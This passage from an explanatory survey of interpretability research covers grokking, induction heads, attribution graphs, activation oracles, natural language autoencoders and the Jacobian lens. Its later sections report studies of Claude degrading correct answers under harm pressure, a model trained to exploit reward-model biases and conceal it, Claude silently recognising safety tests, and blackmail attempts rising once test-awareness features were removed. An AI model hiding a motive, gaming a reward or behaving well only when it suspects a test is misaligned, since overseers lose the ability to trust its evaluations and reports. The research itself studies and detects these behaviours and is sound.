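For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them in its weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c fall on the same point of the circle, which happens when c is the right remainder.

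For 100 + 50, the sum is 150, so the answer modulo 113 should be 37. With k = 14, the number 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, where 37 lies, so 37 scores 1. But 45 lies at 207.1 degrees and scores 0.998, so one circle can barely separate the two. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores 1.4.

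Nanda and colleagues checked that the network works this way. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. When the team replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formula, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Few explanations of any network have passed such strict tests, but this one does not apply to every network that learns the task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second algorithm, nicknamed "Pizza", that other transformers learn for the same sums.

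The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on other pairs for about 10,000 passes through the data. Then its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on them, although the ordinary loss curves stayed flat. The jump came only afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Without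 weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

So the sudden improvement had a gradual cause that the usual measures did not detect. Nanda and colleagues could show this only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network to define their measures, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues describe a later account, from 2023, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. It predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or fall back from the general solution to memorising, and experiments confirmed this.

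### Induction heads

Language models have to continue patterns they have never seen. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a good model predicts "Sally". The rule is to predict B after the sequence A B ... A. It works for any A and B, so a memorised list of word pairs cannot explain the prediction.

Two attention heads in different layers can carry out the rule together. The earlier head copies information from the previous position, so the residual stream at "Sally" also contains the information "comes after Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the later head forms a query that matches the key of any position that comes after "Aunt", so its score is highest at "Sally". The head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

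The later head needs the earlier one because the starting vector at "Sally" contains nothing about the word before it. Patching can test the link between the two heads. If the second input has "Cousin Sally" in the first sentence, replacing the earlier head's output at "Sally" with its output from that run should break the match, even though "Sally" is still there to copy.

Induction heads are a simple mechanism, but they may be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. A 2022 paper in Anthropic's interpretability series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, examines this hypothesis and reports a sudden change during training, when these heads form.

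### Attribution graphs

Nobody knows in advance which heads or neurons to examine in a commercial model. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that starts from an answer and works backwards through the whole model. They first replace the MLPs with a transcoder, which is easier to interpret. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they trained a transcoder with up to 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

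The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, and it is a rather poor copy. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same most likely token as the original on only half of the test prompts left after the team removed the easiest ones.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term at each position and layer,

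error = true MLP output − predicted MLP output

and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the features are right. With useless features the match would be just as good, and the error terms would be doing all the work.

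With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a connection weight. If a "Texas" feature received 6 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 2 from error terms, two thirds of its input would come from "Dallas". An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes about nine tenths of the nodes. The smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

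An error term has no incoming arrows, so a behaviour cannot be traced back past one. In one test, Claude refused a malware request typed in a jumble of capital and small letters. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

### Dallas and the rabbit

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

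Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained both a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and one through "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so Claude must have used the path through the state.

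Rhyme was a harder case, because the cause and the effect are several words apart. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit". The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Claude end the line with "habit", and adding a "green" feature there made it end the line with "green". The same change had no effect at any other position.

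The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between, such as "like", which sets up a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues reasonably call this planning. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because the transcoder has no feature for some words.

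The two cases are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They write that even in these cases, the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Long chains are also less certain than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

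### Why Claude chose the wrong answer

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. The graph for "Aunt Sally" has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it leaves out the match on "Aunt", which is how an induction head finds the word to copy. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is active on the correct option, but it does not show how Claude picked out 1945.

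Anthropic's team has since found a way to fill part of this gap. Queries and keys both depend linearly on the residual stream, so an attention score splits into one term for each pairing of a feature at the query's position with a feature at the key's position. A positive term increases attention to the key's position, and a negative term reduces it. With 200 active features at each position, a single head's attention score has 40,000 terms.

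Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used such pairs to study what they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When each question followed a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, and a model that always gave the wrong answer on purpose would score 0.

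The harmful context mostly did not change which answer Claude represented as true. Goel and colleagues checked this with the feature that marks the correct option. The feature was weaker than usual, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

The attention heads often attended more to the wrong option. If they had selected the right option as usual and a later part of the network, such as the last MLP, had reversed the choice, they would still have attended more to the right one. A late reversal therefore can't be the main cause.

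This left the attention step itself. Normally, a feature for "an answer is needed here" on the query side pairs with the "correct answer" feature on the key side, which raises the score of the right option. That pairing was still there under harm pressure, but the query side now also had a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, this feature is active where a model identifies harm in a request and offers an alternative. It paired with "harm detection" features on the key side, which lowered the score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. "Refuse and redirect" barely interacted with "correct answer". On this account, the heads attend less to text that looks harmful, and the right answer gets less attention than the wrong one because it looks more harmful.

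To test this account, Goel and colleagues pushed the model's activations away from the direction of the "refuse and redirect" feature. Accuracy rose from 48.1 to 93 per cent. It rose just as much when they changed only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers. The second test is better evidence because it removes the problem while leaving the feature's other effects in place.

The explanation of the key side is less secure. If it were complete, weakening "harm detection" on the right option should also help, but it did not consistently do so. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers, so that suppressing one is not enough. They also found that the part of the activations their features fail to capture interacts with "refuse and redirect" in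 ways they do not yet understand. They present the study as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful statements, so the later training must have either created the mechanism or extended an older one to new cases. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when a user describes medical symptoms and Claude recommends a doctor, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and Claude offers a template for a real one.

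### One prompt at a time

Understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). People also make mistakes when they label features. When Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the sum on one path and works out the last digit on another. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could test all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Researchers have no such complete list of inputs for testing features about refusal or deception.

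The result of those hours may apply to only one sentence. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active in only some of the contexts, so a graph for one prompt may share few features with a graph for another, even when the two computations are similar.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

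In May 2025 Anthropic released its tools for use on open models, and in 2026 several research teams tried to automate the labelling. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces neurons in Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features. It groups neurons by the input words they depend on and the output words they promote. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. On questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic descriptions predicted how the groups depended on input words about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted their effects on output words better (0.81 against 0.65). A person still had to choose the number of groups.

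In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group them. This costs about 5 to 60 cents a graph, while a researcher would need one to two hours to do the same work. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 100 two-step questions about capitals. In 97 cases the method found a group for the intermediate state or country, and suppressing that group made the right answer less likely.

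The researchers knew what to look for in those 100 graphs. When they ran the software on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, another model picked ten graphs for people to read, and two of them were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The method ignores the arrows between features, so it lists themes and the reader has to work out the order of the steps. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

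Agents that revise their own labels might help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised label beat the original for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. But each original competed with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good.

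### Long chains of reasoning

An attribution graph explains a single token, but current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that computing a graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, one chip would need two weeks to compute graphs for every token in a 1,000-token answer, not counting the time to interpret them.

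One way around this is to apply circuit tracing only to selected tokens, as in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which builds a compact graph for each sentence of the model's reasoning.

Researchers also have to count the effects that pass through intermediate steps. Suppose a detail in the question contributes 0.1 to the answer directly. It also contributes 0.5 to a sentence of the reasoning, which contributes 0.8 to the answer. A method that counts only direct contributions credits the detail with 0.1 and the sentence with 0.8. Adding the indirect path, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, raises the detail's contribution to 0.5. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a method that adds up all such paths in models that reason about images, so it can trace an answer back to the parts of the picture it came from.

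By default, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one step of a model's written reasoning at a time and measures how the probability of the later steps changes. It makes almost no use of the network's internals. In tests on four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of rival methods. The scores show which steps depend on which, but not how the network gets from one to the next.

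## Can a network's internal states be put into words?

Circuit tracing is slow mainly because people have to interpret the parts. Some researchers have tried to skip this work by training a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in plain English. The descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but harder to verify.

### Asking questions about an activation

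An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models. Each question they put to an oracle contains a placeholder token for every activation it should read. After the oracle's second layer, they take the vector h at the placeholder's position and add the activation v, rescaled to the same length:

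h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle then runs as usual and writes an answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples. In some, the original model had instructions to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that behaviour. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations belonged to.

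The oracles were tested on tasks quite unlike their training. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each been trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. Some of the strongest competing methods did not use the model's internal states, but had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

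A correct answer does not show that the oracle extracted anything from the activation beyond the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct that text from the activation and use it to answer the question. One of the three training tasks trains this skill. The objection is weaker for the secret words, because the prompts did not contain them.

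Questions also suggest answers. If a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. Another problem is that the researcher has to think of the question.

### Descriptions without questions

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dropped the questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation h in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and turns it back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

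L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

As with an SAE, nobody has to know beforehand what the activations mean. The team at Anthropic reports its results as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

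The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, because its output is a vector that changes smoothly with its weights. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, whose weights set the probabilities from which the software randomly draws words. The drawn words can't change by small amounts, so the error has no gradient that could pass back through the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller. If two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the update makes the first more probable and the second less probable.

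This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could learn a private code. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned both copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were at the start of that stage.

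The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text rather than in a code.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's first obvious hint of it, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

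The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly corroborates the descriptions, because they led to a specific guess that could easily have been wrong.

In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team concluded that Claude had registered the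 mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the carrot, which Opus 4.6 also completes with "rabbit". They took the description at the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the other rhyme words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two resulting vectors and added it to the model's activation. The model then completed the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

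That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more informative. In it, a user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit added no number to the text. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

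### Signs that Claude recognised a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent a situation as a test without writing that they do. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had another model read the NLA descriptions for those tokens. They counted a response as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark.

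By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the share was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

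The comparison with ordinary use is important because the method describes 50 tokens per response, and a single mistaken description can make the whole response count as test-aware. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses would count as test-aware. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that, at least on text that doesn't resemble a benchmark.

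Two experiments support the measure. In the first, the team added or subtracted a vector derived from prompts telling Claude it was being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. In the second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure did not rise on any of them, though several of the drops were within noise.

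The measure is still rough. On a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness of being tested than Claude openly expressed. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit remark about being tested did not mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude "believes" anything.

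### Finding a hidden motive

The automated auditing benchmark uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a motive that its trainers planted. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly found in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

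The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent with only other tools, including SAEs. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

So the NLA helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers had also used earlier work on the same model to choose the NLA's layer, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connects them. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents, a simple search did well and the NLA added nothing.

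### How a good reconstruction can mislead

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The false statements usually still relate to the passage's subject, and statements about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations. A statement that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is also more likely to be true. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction kept improving.

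Anyone with the original text can catch such errors. Statements about what the model is doing are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score can't confirm them. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, without any information about what the activation does.

An example based on theirs shows the difference. Suppose activations have two entries and a mean of (0, 0). While a model is drafting a letter, its activation is h = (0.8, 0.6), and experiments have shown that this state makes the model soften bad news. A reconstructor might treat three descriptions as follows:

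| Description | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is softening bad news. | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The text contains "sorry" and "unfortunately". | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The text contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is estimating the reader's social class. | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last description is wrong about what the model is doing, but it scores far better than the first, which is right. Its mention of "sorry" and "unfortunately" is enough to locate the vector, and the false part barely lowers its score, so training would favour it. To find out which description is right, a researcher would have to strengthen the state and see whether the letter became gentler.

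Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for a link between truth and the score. Deleting true statements from descriptions raised the error more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only statements about the input text, not about what the model was doing.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's team treats descriptions as hypotheses and checks them by other means, but they worry that such checks are lacking where they matter most. The experiments on test awareness show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent "I am being tested", "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is a multiple-choice question", and the measure would respond in much the same way in each case. This seems a fair objection to the label, though not to the finding that the descriptions pick up a difference that Claude's written output does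 not show. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports list what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and mark the second part as unverified until an intervention confirms it.

### Longer training and better recipes

If a description can score well without being useful, more training on the score might eventually make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence of this in Qwen3-8B. All their test scores rose steeply over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for telling which period a book came from and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information that would help an auditor with details that help to rebuild the vector.

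Other skills, such as revealing a secret word, kept improving for most of the training, but the skill of showing whether a cue had caused a mistake hardly changed after the early rounds. In the test of this skill, Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, until the last question, where it marked a wrong one. The NLA's description was supposed to show whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. The lack of progress may be because the activations contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the square. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

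Their improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model also rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. Using this reward from the start made the descriptions vague. The improved version did better on most of their tests.

One of their experiments bears on whether such tools merely reconstruct the text. They asked Qwen to judge the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read a few NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. The NLA apparently brought out information that Qwen's activations contain but its answers do not. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an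 NLA has less to add on these tests for a model that strong.

Outside Anthropic, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the NLAs that the company had released for four open models. They combined the activations for three words, as in king − man + woman. The NLAs' descriptions of the result named the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. They then subtracted a model's activations from those of versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word, and the descriptions of the differences revealed most of the secret words. However, NLAs did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models fine-tuned on harmful advice.

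Compute also limits the use of NLAs. Training one for Gemma 3 27B with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The trained NLA then has to write hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, which rules out running it on every token of a long transcript.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, is much cheaper. It gives a ranked list of single words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the vector h_ℓ at one position would change the final vector h_final at that position and every later one:

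J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The result is a table of rates, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts. In a single prompt, the rates depend on how the model is using the information there. The average, J_ℓ, shows which words a vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last steps to get a probability for every token.

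At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are clearly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation that a small set of these directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it strongly influences some kinds of reasoning.

The researchers showed this by swapping words. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude answered "6". Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

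Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8", so Claude seems to have used "spider" before it computed "8". This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction contained some of "8" and that swapping it changed the answer directly.

A further test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The team built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, although it held only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed. This is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model depends on, not just convenient labels.

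The same word can also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when made at double strength. They failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of one neuroscientific theory, a limited store whose contents many separate brain processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the two. The comparison is about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory assigns to the brain.

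### Silent suspicions and automatic skills

The lens provides some of the evidence about test awareness that Šekrst and Geld found missing. In the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space. When the team removed the directions for these words and related directions, the share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The state had prevented some bad behaviour, whatever we call it, though Claude still refused in most cases without it, usually on ethical grounds.

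Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model with the planted motive from the auditing benchmark. "Reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's list even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a normal model. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor of a new model would not.

Much of what a language model does bypasses the J-space. The team gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The information about the language must also exist in a form that the swap did not change.

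Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, had similarly uneven effects. Claude almost entirely lost the ability to do two-step reasoning, but it did hardly any worse at answering multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

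The lens also shows little in the first third of the layers, and nobody knows whether the method fails there or there is nothing to put into words. It can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (text that smuggles instructions to a model) appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how words relate to each other, so a reader can't tell from a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" which of them is a property of which.

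The automatic processing is probably the most serious gap for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might not appear in the J-space if training has reinforced it until it no longer needs deliberate reasoning.

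## How can we tell whether an explanation is true?

NLA descriptions, feature labels and circuit diagrams can all be convincing but false. A large network has so many parts that some of them will fit almost any explanation. Neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem with brain scans in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains thousands of spots, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by accident, about 50 in every thousand will be false discoveries.

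*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has this problem and some deeper ones. A standard statistical correction removes the false result in the salmon study, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. Nor does it help when a researcher claims more than the measurement shows, for instance by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses the information the probe reads.

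Researchers have four main tests for an explanation:

- It should predict the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody used to find it. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b only partly passed this test.
- Interventions should have the effects that the explanation implies.
- The method that produced the explanation should find much less in a network with random weights.
- The explanation should help more than a black-box method does, such as asking the model for its reasons.

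### Explanations of untrained networks

The comparison with a random network became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that seem to matter for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the score for a class such as "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the maps changed.

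The simple maps changed, as they should. Maps from a popular variant called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the classifier had lost everything it had learned. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a neural network. People presumably trusted these maps because they outlined the right object.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. If an image contains one object, even a poor method is likely to highlight it. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed the test.

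Researchers have since run similar sanity checks on language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They scored automatically generated descriptions of the latents by how well each description predicted where its latent was active. In many settings the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

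An SAE can find an easily described latent for "cat" even in a random network, because the network gives the word the same starting vector every time. In the trained models, but not in the random copies, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. The descriptions may therefore have been accurate in both cases, but a high score was not evidence that the network had learned anything.

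Other measures do better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs for a trained and a random Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs scored clearly higher on most tests that use labelled data, but lower on one. In the same comparison, ordinary probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. Someone who saw only the 94 per cent would credit training with a lot of information that was already in the words.

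### Two circuits for one logic gate

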